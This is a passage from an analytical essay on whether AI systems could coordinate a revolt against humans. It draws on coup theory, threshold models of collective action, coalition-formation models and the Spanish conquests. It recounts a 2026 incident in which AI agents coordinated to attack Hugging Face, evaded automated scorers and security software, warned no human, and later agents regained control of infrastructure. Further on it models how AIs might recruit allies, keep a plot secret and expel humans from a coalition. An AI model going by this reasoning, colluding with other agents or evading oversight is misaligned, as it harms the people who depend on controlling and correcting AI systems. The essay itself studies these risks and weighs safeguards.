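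Cotra was expressing alarm, not reporting a measurement. The agents did act together against the wishes of the people in charge of them, and none warned a human. But when they reasoned about avoiding detection, they nearly always meant detection by the automated scorer or security software. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan to take control of anything beyond what seemed useful for passing it.

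In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the events matched people's predictions about AI in more ways than he had expected. The agents' cooperation only partly matches Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns AIs that cooperate despite having different aims. These agents were mostly copies of one model and needed the same discovery.

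Some of what the group made outlasted its members. After July 13, another set of agents found the board again and began signing their messages too. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents in a separate test run, based on a different internal model, found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

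## How coups and revolts get started

An agent that posted on the OpenAI message board in July 2026 lost almost nothing if no other agent replied, but a person who starts a revolt that nobody joins may lose their job, their freedom or their life. The risk to each person falls as more people join, because the police can arrest ten protesters in an afternoon but not a million. People who hate their government may therefore stay at home for years, even if nearly everyone around them hates it too.

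Discontent makes people more willing to revolt, but they also need to expect others to join them. Suppose a dissident values taking part in a successful revolt at 10, taking part in a failed one at −30, and staying at home at 0. If the revolt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected value of joining is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), so she joins only if *p* is above 75%. If she hated the government twice as much, and so valued success at 20, she would join if *p* were above 60%. But if she thought the chance of success was 20%, she would join only if she valued success at more than 120.

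A dissident may also stay away because she will benefit from the new government whether or not she helped bring it about. This doesn't always stop people. *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (Saxonberg, 1999) points out that the 1989 demonstrations in Czechoslovakia took place after working hours, when nobody could check who came or punish those who stayed at home.

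### Why it isn't enough for everyone to know

Two colonels, A and B, both want to overthrow the government, and either will fail if he moves alone. A friend privately tells each of them that the other is disloyal to the government. Each now knows he has a possible ally, but A doesn't know that B has heard anything about him. If B still thinks A is loyal, B will keep his regiment in barracks, and A would march alone. The friend could go back and tell A that B knows. But B may not know about this second visit, so B must allow that A may still be holding back. However many private visits the friend makes, some such doubt remains.

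If the friend tells both colonels in the same room, each sees the other hear it, so the doubts all disappear at once and their disloyalty becomes common knowledge. A demonstration likewise makes discontent common knowledge across a whole city, which is one reason a government might tolerate complaints in kitchens but not in the main square.

A revolt may not start even when discontent is common knowledge, because each colonel might still expect the other to lose his nerve. Rebels therefore also try to show that they have support. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) argues that a small revolutionary group may do this by carrying out attacks, because citizens believe it could not produce much violence without help from the people around it.

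### One person's threshold

People differ in how many others they need to see join a riot before they will join too. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this a person's threshold and defines it as a share of the group. He imagines 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0% to 99%, one person at each percentage. The person at 0% will riot alone and breaks a window. The person at 1% then joins, those two bring in the person at 2%, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

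If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. The size of a riot is therefore a poor guide to how angry the crowd is.

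The spread of the thresholds can matter as much as their average. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, the riot stops at about 4 people. At 13, just enough people have low thresholds to keep the riot growing, and all 100 join.

Identical AI copies in identical situations would all have the same threshold. If each of 100 copies needs even one other to act first, none will start. But the copies might also act on what they expect the others to do. If a signal then leads every copy to expect the others to act, all 100 will act at once.

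| Group of 100 | How many act |
|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 100 |
| The same, but with the 1 changed to a 2 | 1 |
| Every threshold is 30, with no signal | 0 |
| Every threshold is 30, and all expect the others to act | 100 |

In a mixed crowd, the people with the lowest thresholds usually cause trouble early, which warns the government. Identical copies might give no such warning. They would also be very unlikely to start a revolt by accident. If random variation gave each of 100 copies a 1% chance of acting alone, the chance of 30 doing so would be negligible. Real instances face different situations, so their thresholds would vary somewhat. A few would act early, and some would never join.

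### Coups as a guessing game

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which officers guess what other officers will do and try to end up on the side that most will choose. He draws on data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He rejects the ideas that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and that it is like an election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

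Army unit A might favour the coup and unit B the government, but both would rather be on the same side than fight each other.

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A joins if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that B will. B joins only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that A will, but it will then support a coup it dislikes. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana described something similar. They said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice and that they picked the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Officers' reluctance to sacrifice soldiers for a lost cause may also explain why most coups involve few deaths, as The Strategy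 Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes.

Plotters therefore need to make the coup look inevitable. Singh explains in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that they try to seize the main radio or television station, silence the others and announce that they have already won. If officers believe this, they support the plotters and the coup succeeds. A broadcast works better than private messages because everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too. Soldiers occupy the parliament building to show everybody who is in charge, even though it has no tactical value. It also helps if a general makes the announcement himself, since he probably wouldn't appear in public unless he expected to succeed. In Spain in 1981, the king used the same method to defeat a coup, condemning it on television in his military uniform.

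There have been several struggles over a radio transmitter in Ghana. In May 1979, Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer, and six other soldiers tried and failed to overthrow the military government. Rawlings was awaiting execution when soldiers freed him on June 4, according to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections. The soldiers took him to the national radio station, where he announced that "the ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country", as allAfrica quotes him.

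They had not taken over yet. Africa Confidential reports that the head of the army later shot his way into the same station and announced that the coup had failed, then appealed for talks instead. Rawlings came back and attacked the general's position with armoured cars. The general died in the fighting, and the government fell. Both sides evidently thought the broadcast was worth fighting for, but neither announcement settled the outcome.

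A 1967 coup attempt by other soldiers in Ghana fits Singh's theory less well, although he uses it as support. The plotters controlled the broadcasts, and the confusion discouraged senior officers from resisting, but some middle-ranking officers loyal to the government then arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging here.

### Hatred that nobody can see

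Revolts can surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled 16 months later. In December 1978, the aides of Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from France, were still looking for a country that would take him when his visa ran out. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) gives these examples and explains the surprise by preference falsification, in which people who dislike their government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak.

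In his model, people gain or lose from the side they publicly support, and they do better on a side with more supporters. They also suffer from pretending to believe what they don't. Each person has too little influence on the outcome to take it into account. Let *x* be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of the population that supports it openly. In a simple version, supporting the government is worth 10(1 − *S*) + 8(1 − *x*), and supporting the opposition is worth 10*S* + 8*x*. The person changes sides when

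*S* > 0.9 − 0.8*x*.

If everyone's *x* is 0.5, nobody openly joins the opposition until half the population already has. If the government becomes so hated that everyone's *x* rises to 1, the threshold falls to 10%. The government still appears to have everyone's support, but a protest by 15% of the population, which would have died out before, now brings in everybody else.

Kuran applied this to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). By hiding their hostility, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. When some lost their fear of showing what they thought, open opposition could grow very fast. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Susanne Lohmann gives a related explanation of 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the marches revealed how bad the East German government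 was, and that turnout fell once there was little left to learn from them.

The theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure the preferences that people hide before a revolt. It explains why observers were surprised, but they can't use it to predict which apparently stable government will fall next, because a government that everyone secretly hates looks much like one that everyone supports.

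### What expectations leave out

Expectations may matter less than military strength. Singh found that coups led by higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*, gives the success rates as almost 70% for coups led by generals, just over 40% for middle-ranking officers and under 30% for lower ranks. Singh thinks that senior officers find it easier to convince others that they have won. But Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, points out that generals also command more troops. The same figures would therefore fit the idea that coups are battles. Sutton adds that Singh's statistical case rests on just two factors, rank and the results of earlier coups.

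Both explanations also fit the failed Turkish coup of 2016. Singh stresses that the plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement and did not shut down CNN Türk in time to keep President Erdoğan off the air. The Washington Institute emphasises that the plotters had no real support in the army, which made up 65% of the armed forces, and that they started early because Turkish intelligence had discovered the plot. A better broadcast might have won over more units, but the plotters may have had no convincing message because they had too few troops.

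The Soviet coup of 1991 is better evidence for Singh's argument, because the stronger side lost. Orbach recounts that the plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

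Grievances and loyalties also influence what people expect others to do. When German officers tried to kill Hitler and take power in July 1944, both they and their opponents believed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Once it was clear that he had survived, assurances that the whole army supported the coup were no longer credible. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards a coup until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. Orbach uses both cases to argue that Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. But the cases are also consistent with the idea that officers follow one another, and they show that a shared belief about whom soldiers will obey can decide which side everyone takes.

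*Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by Opp, Voss and Gern, reports a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, which found that political discontent was a major cause of joining the demonstrations. This supports the view that grievance matters, though by then people knew that the protests had succeeded and may have remembered being braver or angrier than they were. Kuran's theory also depends on discontent, since people who genuinely support the government have much higher thresholds for joining a protest. The threat of force was also present throughout. Kuran notes that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and send in the Red Army.

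### What AIs would need to start a revolt

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has described how AIs no more capable than people might defeat humanity by force of numbers. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compares the AIs to a population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government and waits for an opportunity to act together.

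But Karnofsky assumes, rather than argues, that the AIs would coordinate against people, because he is asking what would happen if they did. He thinks it's unclear whether AIs would share many goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, though he gives each a reasonably high probability if developers build them in very similar ways.

Such a revolt could start only if many AIs wanted something that people would not let them have. Each would also have to believe that enough others wanted it too and would act at the same time. Every AI that knew about the plan would have to keep it secret.

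Some AIs might join a revolt at a lower chance of success than people would, because they have less to lose. In the first example, a dissident loses 30 if the revolt fails, so she needs a 75% chance of success. An instance that will stop running tonight anyway might count failure as a loss of only 1, and would then join at any chance above about 9%. But an instance that cares so little about its own future may also care little about who governs after it is gone.

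It would also be hard for a disloyal AI to find out how many others agree with it. AIs that hide their aims from people also hide them from each other, so a disloyal AI would see only helpful assistants, much as a secret dissident in East Germany saw mostly obedient citizens. Unlike the dissident, an AI with copies can use its own aims as evidence about theirs, because its copies probably share any disloyalty that comes from its weights. Its aims are much weaker evidence about other models. They may also mislead it about its copies if its disloyalty comes from something it read recently, or if it wants its own survival, which gives its copies no reason to help.

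AIs that are good at predicting each other can still fail to start a revolt, because if every copy correctly predicts that the others will wait, they all wait. A call to revolt could change that prediction, but the AIs would have to believe it was genuine. They might doubt it, since researchers often put models into invented situations to see whether they misbehave. If an AI thinks that 19 in 20 such calls are tests or mistakes, it can put the chance of success at no more than 5%, which is too low even for the instance with almost nothing to lose.

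Informers are another danger for rebels. Coup plots start small because a government will probably discover a plot that too many people know about, as Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey* explains. If each agent that knows of a plan has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the plan has a 90% chance of staying secret among 10 agents, 37% among 100 and almost none among 1,000.

The chances that different copies of a model will report a plot are not independent. If a developer succeeds in training the model to report plots, every copy is a potential informer and a plot could hardly include any of them, but if the training fails, it may fail in every copy at once. None of the OpenAI agents in July 2026 warned a human, which is a reason to test whether agents will report plots before relying on them to do so.

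A reward for informing can also discourage a weakly committed AI from joining. If reporting the plan were worth 5 to the dissident in the first example, she would join only if the chance of success were above 87.5%.

In Singh's account, officers often joined coups they had no wish to start. If AIs behaved like them, a revolt might need only a few committed members, and the rest would join once it seemed to be winning. An AI might join to avoid being on the losing side, or because it had learned to go along with other agents. The OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face much more readily after one of them had confirmed a way in.

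The same tendency can protect people. As long as AIs expect most others to keep obeying their developers, an AI that wants to be on the winning side has a reason to obey too. Singh thinks successful coups make later ones look more likely to succeed, and failed coups make them look less likely to. If that is also true of AIs, how people handle the first small revolts could affect whether other AIs join a larger one.

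## Who would ally with whom

An AI that joins a revolt to be on the winning side also has to consider what happens after victory, when the winners must divide what they have won and some may be able to get rid of others. A good ally therefore adds enough strength to win, does not ask for too much, and cannot turn on its partners later.

### Just large enough to win

In 1962, the political scientist William Riker argued that people form coalitions just large enough to win. Suppose five equally strong AIs compete for a prize worth 60, and any three of them can take it. If the winners split the prize equally, three get 20 each, four get 15, and five get 12, so the first three have no reason to admit anyone else.

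Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* gives Riker's conditions: one side's gain must be the other's loss, and the players must be rational, know everything relevant and be able to pay one another. Outside such ideal games, Riker expected people to stop recruiting when they believe they have enough support. AIs unsure how hard humans would fight might therefore gather more allies than they needed.

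A coalition of the smallest winning size can still break up. If three AIs get 20 each, one of the two outsiders can offer two of them 25 each and keep 10 for itself. The AI that loses its place can then make an offer of its own. Kenneth Shepsle, another political scientist, raised this objection to Riker. He accepted that bargaining pushes coalitions towards the smallest winning size, but not that it keeps them at that size.

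Riker's argument gives AIs a reason to exclude any humans or other AIs their coalition doesn't need in order to win.

### Who will be expelled next

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed in 2008 that members of a coalition also consider what their partners will do once the outsiders are gone. Their theory is about dictatorships, where no court protects a member when the others turn against it. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

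Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel the rest, and the same rule then applies to those who remain. At the end, the survivors share the prize in proportion to their power.

A has 3 units of power, B has 4 and C has 5, so any two of them have a majority and can expel the third. But if A and B expel C, B will have 4 of the remaining 7 units and can then expel A. A foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of every other pair also refuses, because the stronger member would have more than half of the pair's power. No pair forms, and all three stay.

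If D joins with a power of 10, it needs only one partner to win, but it could then expel that partner. It could even expel two partners, since B and C together have only 9. A, B and C have 12 of the total 22 and already know they are safe with one another, so they expel D, even though D is the strongest.

Finally, raising C's power from 5 to 8 in the group of three destroys the arrangement that protected everyone. C then has 8 of the total 15 and can expel both of the others.

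The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's prediction that 20 superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. If the AIs have almost equal power, a group of three is stable, but a group of four isn't, because three of its members can expel the fourth and be safe afterwards. Groups of five and six break up in the same way. Seven is stable, because any group big enough to expel the rest would itself break up. The next stable size is 15, so without binding agreements, 15 of the 20 AIs would expel the other five. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who assumes that superintelligences could make their agreements hold, but it shows how much his prediction depends on that assumption.

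People don't always look ahead as far as the theory assumes. In a laboratory version with powers of 20, 35 and 45, the theory predicted that all three players would stay together, but they rarely did so in more than half of the games. Stronger players tended to propose a pair with the weakest player, and about half of the weakest players accepted, although their partner could then expel them. Players chose more wisely with experience, but humans facing AIs might get only one attempt.

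### When humans would be safe

Suppose A, B and C are AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5, and humans are a fourth party. The table shows who remains at different levels of human power.

| Humans' power | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 13 | Humans alone |
| 10 | A, B and C |
| 2 | A, B and the humans |
| 0.5 | A, B and C |

At 13, humans have more than half of the total and don't need anyone's consent. At 10, they are in D's position. They are still much stronger than any one AI, but each AI has reason to fear allying with them.

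With a strength of 2, the humans are the weakest party but still safe. A and B would rather ally with them than with C, because the humans take a smaller share of the prize. A would get 3/12 with B and C, but 3/9 with B and the humans. The humans also protect A. Together they have a strength of 5 against B's 4, so B can't expel them both.

If the humans have 0.5, they and A have only 3.5 between them. If they joined B in expelling C, B could then expel them both. A is now safer with B and C, so the three AIs expel the humans.

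A weak party is safe while a stronger one needs it as a counterweight. Its safety depends on the AIs distrusting each other, whether or not they like it. When humans have 2 of the 14 units of power, AIs B and C together have 9. If C could bind itself never to expel B, the two of them could expel everyone else, including the humans. It therefore matters a great deal whether AIs can merge or read one another's code, since either ability could make such a commitment credible.

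Binding promises could also help humans. With 10 of the 22, humans lose because A, B and C all expect them to betray any partner. If a law guaranteed A 30% of the prize for siding with the humans, A would accept, since it gets only 25% in the coalition of AIs, and the two would have 13. B and C might then offer A more than 30%, since they would otherwise get nothing. Humans could have to give A a large share of the prize to keep its help, but they would no longer face a united coalition.

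*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested how promises affect the choice of partners. In each game, one strong player and three weak ones voted on how to divide some money. The strong player needed one partner to form a majority, while the weak players could form one without the strong player only if all three joined.

In some games, players agreed on how to divide the money when they formed a coalition. Giving the strong player more votes in these games did not significantly change its chance of being in the winning coalition. In other games, players formed a coalition first and divided the money later, and the division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. If the strong player has 3 votes and each weak player has 2, the strong player and one weak player have 5 votes together, and both must agree on the division. If the strong player has 5 votes, it holds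 5 of the pair's 7 and can keep all the money.

When the strong player could dictate the division, it was in the winning coalition significantly less often and earned less on average, evidently because the weak players saw the danger. Letting players say beforehand how they meant to divide the money did not solve the problem. So a very capable AI might find it hard to recruit either humans or weaker AIs by promising to be generous, unless it could bind itself to keep the promise.

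The theory assumes that power is a single number known to everyone, and that expulsion always succeeds without losses. In reality, a coalition that tried to expel an AI might lose, or destroy much of what it wanted. Egorov and Sonin note that in many dictatorships no single person rules without limits, and factions that can't defeat each other remain in balance. Humans could survive in such a balance even when the theory predicts that they would be expelled.

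### Whether the sides would be AIs and humans

In the theory, AIs and humans are just players with different amounts of power, so anyone who expects AIs to ally against humans needs to explain why the AIs would choose each other.

Yudkowsky's reason is that humans could not take part in agreements between superintelligences, because people can't reason reliably about the systems' code. Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI risk, thinks the conclusion follows even without any exotic way of making agreements. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, he argues that powerful groups often hate each other and still exploit weaker ones together, because they can negotiate with each other faster than with the weak.

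He imagines a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is good, and the nation considers it, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. In those meetings the two nations bargain over trade, make threats and hint at the tribe's proposal. The rival becomes suspicious, which would make the trap harder to carry out, and it makes a better offer than the tribe's. In the end the two nations agree to divide the land without the tribe present, though neither is loyal to the other.

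AIs could have this advantage, since two of them might exchange a thousand messages while a human official read one. But current models learn to communicate mostly from human writing, and they can explain an offer to a person about as well as to another model. Faster communication also doesn't make a promise believable. If the two nations in the story expected to betray each other, more meetings would not necessarily help.

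One reader of Ruthenis's essay objected that developers need not let an AI negotiate. A system could handle each request without remembering earlier ones or learning who sent it. Some AI services could work this way, but developers increasingly want agents that work for days and remember what they have done. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 also found their own way to exchange messages.

Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would naturally see themselves as one side. Kokotajlo compared them to humans who took control of the world from horses. Hanson answered that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AIs will start out serving particular people and organisations. When two companies compete, each company's AI may have more in common with its own company than with the rival's AI.

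This is a serious objection if developers succeed in making AIs loyal to the people they serve. If they fail, an AI may serve its company only as long as that suits it. Kokotajlo made this point with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Its laws allow the islanders to use European inventions but not to understand them. Cliffs protect the island from invasion, so Europeans can enter only with permission. The islanders bring them in as slaves, servants and craftsmen.

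The Europeans' goods and skills are so useful that the number of Europeans keeps growing. By 1800, they outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and do nearly all the work, including management and research. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would have lost control or died by then, even though every European had arrived to serve them.

The story is a good reply to anyone who thinks that starting out as servants would keep AIs subordinate. But Kokotajlo chose servants who share a homeland and a culture, and whose employers can't change what the servants want. AIs from rival companies have less reason to feel that they belong together, and developers can retrain them. The laws of Atlantis also stop the islanders from ever catching up. Kokotajlo intended this, because he expects that humans won't be able to keep up with AIs however hard they try.

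If AIs' aims were unrelated, each AI might be as much at odds with other AIs as with humans. They would then need some other reason to ally against humans in particular. One possible reason is that humans can switch AIs off or retrain them. AIs that want to avoid this share an interest, even if they agree on nothing else. Kokotajlo also thinks that an alliance of all AIs against humans is the most natural one for them to settle on, because they wouldn't have to choose which AI to leave out.

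Another reader of Ruthenis's essay suggested that any AIs that care about people to some degree would side with humanity, and that the others would form an opposing alliance. He compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. On this view, humans may not need to align every AI, as long as the aligned ones are strong enough to make an alliance with humans worth joining.

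Experiments on present models do not suggest much solidarity among AIs. In the replication of Potter and Song's shutdown tests, models protected a human employee about as much as another AI. The attack on Hugging Face is little evidence of how rivals with different aims would behave, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model. But no present model has had a realistic chance to join other AIs in defeating humanity, and a model might choose differently if it had one.

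### The price of an informer

Ruthenis argues that the AIs would have no reason to include humans in their agreement, since each new member means a smaller share for the others. But humans only need one AI that knows of the plan and is willing to reveal it.

Suppose four AIs plan to seize control and share the gains equally, with a 60% chance of success. Each can expect 15% of the gains on average, so an AI that cares only about its average share would accept a guaranteed 16% to inform on the others. If each additional resource matters less to it than the last, it would accept less. For example, if it values a share at the square root of its size, a guaranteed 9% is worth as much to it as a 60% chance of 25%.

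But the first AI must believe that people will keep their word. If it thinks they will do so only half the time, it would need an offer of more than 30%. People have some advantages in making a believable offer. Courts will enforce their contracts, but not a plot to seize power. Members of a revolt also learn that the others are willing to break rules, which gives them less reason to trust each other to divide the gains as agreed.

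People may not offer AIs a reward for informing on each other, however. A company can pay an AI in money or computing time, but it can't grant legal rights that later governments will respect, so a government would have to back any large promise. And if AIs became much more capable than people, several might accuse each other of plotting, with evidence that no person could follow. The reward would then attract false reports along with true ones.

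### Trade with a weakening partner

Barnett expects law and trade to survive even if AIs become far more powerful than people. He points out that agents with different aims and unequal power often compromise and create laws, because even the strongest usually lose less by working within a legal system than by going to war. Some AIs may coordinate better with each other than with humans, but he doesn't think this alone would lead them to overthrow the system. He also expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so people would have time to notice and respond before any group of AIs could act as one.

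Fearon's bargaining model supports the first part of this argument, but the terms of peace can become much worse for one side. Suppose humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 5% of what they are contesting. Both sides would then prefer any deal that leaves humans with 45–55% to fighting. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95%, that range falls to 0–10%, so humans could be left with nothing.

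A small share might still be enough for humans. If AIs made the economy 20 times as large, 10% of it would be twice the size of today's whole economy. But humans would keep that share only while the AIs had a reason to respect it, and humans' bargaining position might keep getting worse.

Kokotajlo's reply to Barnett and Hanson depends on this change over time. He accepts that the first alliances might include both AIs and humans. For example, all the AIs but one might join with humans to defeat the remaining AI. But the winners would then have to decide whom to get rid of next, and AIs would be gaining power while humans were losing it. He expects humans to become more of a burden than a help to their allies at some point. Those allies might even fight better without humans, since they wouldn't have to worry about harming civilians.

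In the table of powers, humans go from safe to expelled when their power falls from 2 to 0.5, even though the AIs are no more united than before. Kokotajlo also thinks AIs might win human supporters with false promises, so humans could believe they were choosing between allies when neither side meant to keep its promises.

This argument is strongest if the balance of power among AIs stabilizes as humans grow weaker. If AIs keep overtaking one another, the weaker ones will often need whatever help they can get. Humans could also try to stay useful by keeping physical control of power stations and chip factories while they are still strong. And an AI that stood to lose from the next expulsion would have its own reasons to protect the rules. Barnett's case is therefore easier to make when many AIs feel insecure.

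### How Cortés found allies

The Spanish conquests in America show how invaders who fight each other can still defeat much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 soldiers. The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire from Tenochtitlan, could raise far larger armies, but they had many enemies and resentful subjects. The Totonacs on the coast, who paid tribute to the Mexica, were the first to ally with Cortés.

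Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztec empire had surrounded and fought for decades. The Tlaxcalans attacked the Spaniards at first, but after several battles they decided the Spaniards would be more useful as allies against the empire.

The Spaniards were divided too. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent a force larger than Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left Tenochtitlan with some of his men, defeated the force and recruited most of its soldiers. While he was away, his deputy massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Soon after Cortés returned, the Mexica drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them.

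That was the best chance to get rid of the Spaniards. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, and the Mexica asked the Tlaxcalans to change sides. Xicotencatl the Younger, a Tlaxcalan commander, was in favour, but other leaders preferred to stay with the Spaniards and prevailed. In 1521, fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies besieged and took Tenochtitlan. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged during the campaign.

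Tlaxcala was rewarded for its alliance with the Spanish. It kept its own council until the end of Spanish rule, and the Crown did not hand its people over to individual colonists, as it did with many others. Its leaders sent delegations to Spain to defend these privileges. But the Tlaxcalans still owed some tribute, and epidemics killed much of the population.

Other allies did worse. The leaders of Huejotzingo, which had also helped Cortés, wrote to the Spanish king in 1560 to complain that they were paying heavy tribute despite their loyalty. The Totonac city of Cempoala, the first to welcome Cortés, had lost nearly all its people by the end of the century.

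Tlaxcala's experience gives some support to Barnett, because a weaker ally used Spanish law to keep part of what the Spaniards had promised it. It also gives some support to Kokotajlo, because the Spaniards needed their allies less once Tenochtitlan had fallen, and the allies no longer had the leverage to renegotiate.

### The conquerors' war in Peru

The conquest of Peru is a harder test of the hope that rivalry among AIs would protect people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and many of Atahualpa's opponents were willing to work with the Spaniards. So were peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca.

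Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro soon quarrelled over who should control Cusco, the Inca capital. In 1536, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made ruler because they expected him to obey, rebelled and besieged the city with a huge army. The siege was failing when Almagro returned from an expedition to Chile in 1537. He negotiated with Manco but could not reach an agreement, and then seized Cusco from Pizarro's brothers.

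The two sides fought outside Cusco in 1538. Pizarro's men won, and his brother Hernando had Almagro executed. Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541. A governor sent by the king defeated them the following year, but another of Pizarro's brothers then led a rebellion against the Crown and killed the king's viceroy. Royal forces did not put down the rebellion until 1548.

The Spaniards therefore spent about ten years fighting one another in a country they had only just conquered, yet Spain kept it. Manco tried to exploit their quarrels by taking in several of Almagro's followers who had fled from Pizarro's faction, but they murdered him. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572. The Spaniards' divisions may have helped the Incas hold out longer, but did not restore their empire.

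### What carries over to AIs

Peru is good evidence that conquerors can fight each other and still keep control of the people they have conquered. Rivals can also agree on how to share land that belongs to neither of them. In a 1494 treaty, Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and divided the lands beyond Europe between them. The inhabitants had no part in the treaty. Kokotajlo has this kind of arrangement in mind when he warns that the rules AIs make to keep the peace among themselves need not protect humans.

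But the conquests don't show that rivalry never helps the weak. Critics of Ruthenis pointed out that colonial powers often fought each other with native allies on both sides, and that outcomes varied greatly. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot, and the choice of ally probably mattered. Cortés and Pizarro are also famous because they succeeded. Many expeditions failed, and a fair estimate of how often small invading forces win would have to include them.

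Disease helped the Spaniards in a way that it might not help AIs. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Mexica ruler Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. It killed the Spaniards' allies too, but few Spaniards, because most had caught it as children. Disease may also have started the Inca civil war, since many historians believe an epidemic killed the previous ruler. AIs would be immune to any human disease, and a hostile AI might try to make one, but an epidemic might not arrive when they needed it.

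Distance also protected the Spaniards. No Inca army could threaten Spain, and ships kept bringing men, horses and weapons to Peru. AIs have no such homeland. They run on computers that people built, in places that people can reach, and they need a constant supply of electricity. These weaknesses would matter less if AIs had already taken over power stations and data centres, as the Europeans did in Kokotajlo's Atlantis.

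The Spaniards also had a king. Pizarro and Almagro both wanted him to recognise their claims, and he could send a governor when their war got out of hand. Rival AIs might have no such authority above them, and could fight until they had destroyed one another or most of what they were fighting over. Humans could escape being conquered that way but still be caught in the war.

The Tlaxcalans had feared the Mexica for generations and had known the Spaniards for a few weeks. They chose the ally that seemed most useful against their main enemy, which was reasonable given what they knew. Neither they nor the Spaniards' other local allies were choosing between Europeans and Native Americans. This supports Hanson's doubt that sides form by kind, but it is little comfort to humans, who are divided too. A government that fears a rival state more than it fears its own AIs has much the same reason to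 rely on them as Tlaxcala had to rely on Cortés.

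## What civil wars show about alliances between rebels

Cortés and the Tlaxcalans fought together because both wanted to defeat the Mexica. A common enemy is also one of the main reasons to expect AIs with unrelated aims to ally against humans. Civil wars show how well such alliances hold, because several rebel groups often fight the same government.

Fotini Christia, in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, studied 53 wars with more than two sides, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Groups changed alliances at least once in 45 of these wars and three or more times in 27. Alliances in a given war changed about once every three years on average, and 46% of the original groups later split or fell to an internal takeover. All the original groups stayed intact in only six wars.

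### The war over Kabul

Communists seized power in Afghanistan in 1978, and Soviet troops invaded in December 1979 to keep a communist government in place. The rebels, who called themselves mujahedin, belonged to rival parties. Seven had headquarters in Pakistan, whose intelligence service gave each a share of American and Saudi weapons. Iran supported others. The parties sometimes fought one another, but most saw the Soviet army as their main enemy.

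The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and the government survived for three more years with Soviet aid. Early in 1992, after the aid had ended, Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek general who had fought for the government, changed sides and joined the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud, and Kabul fell in April.

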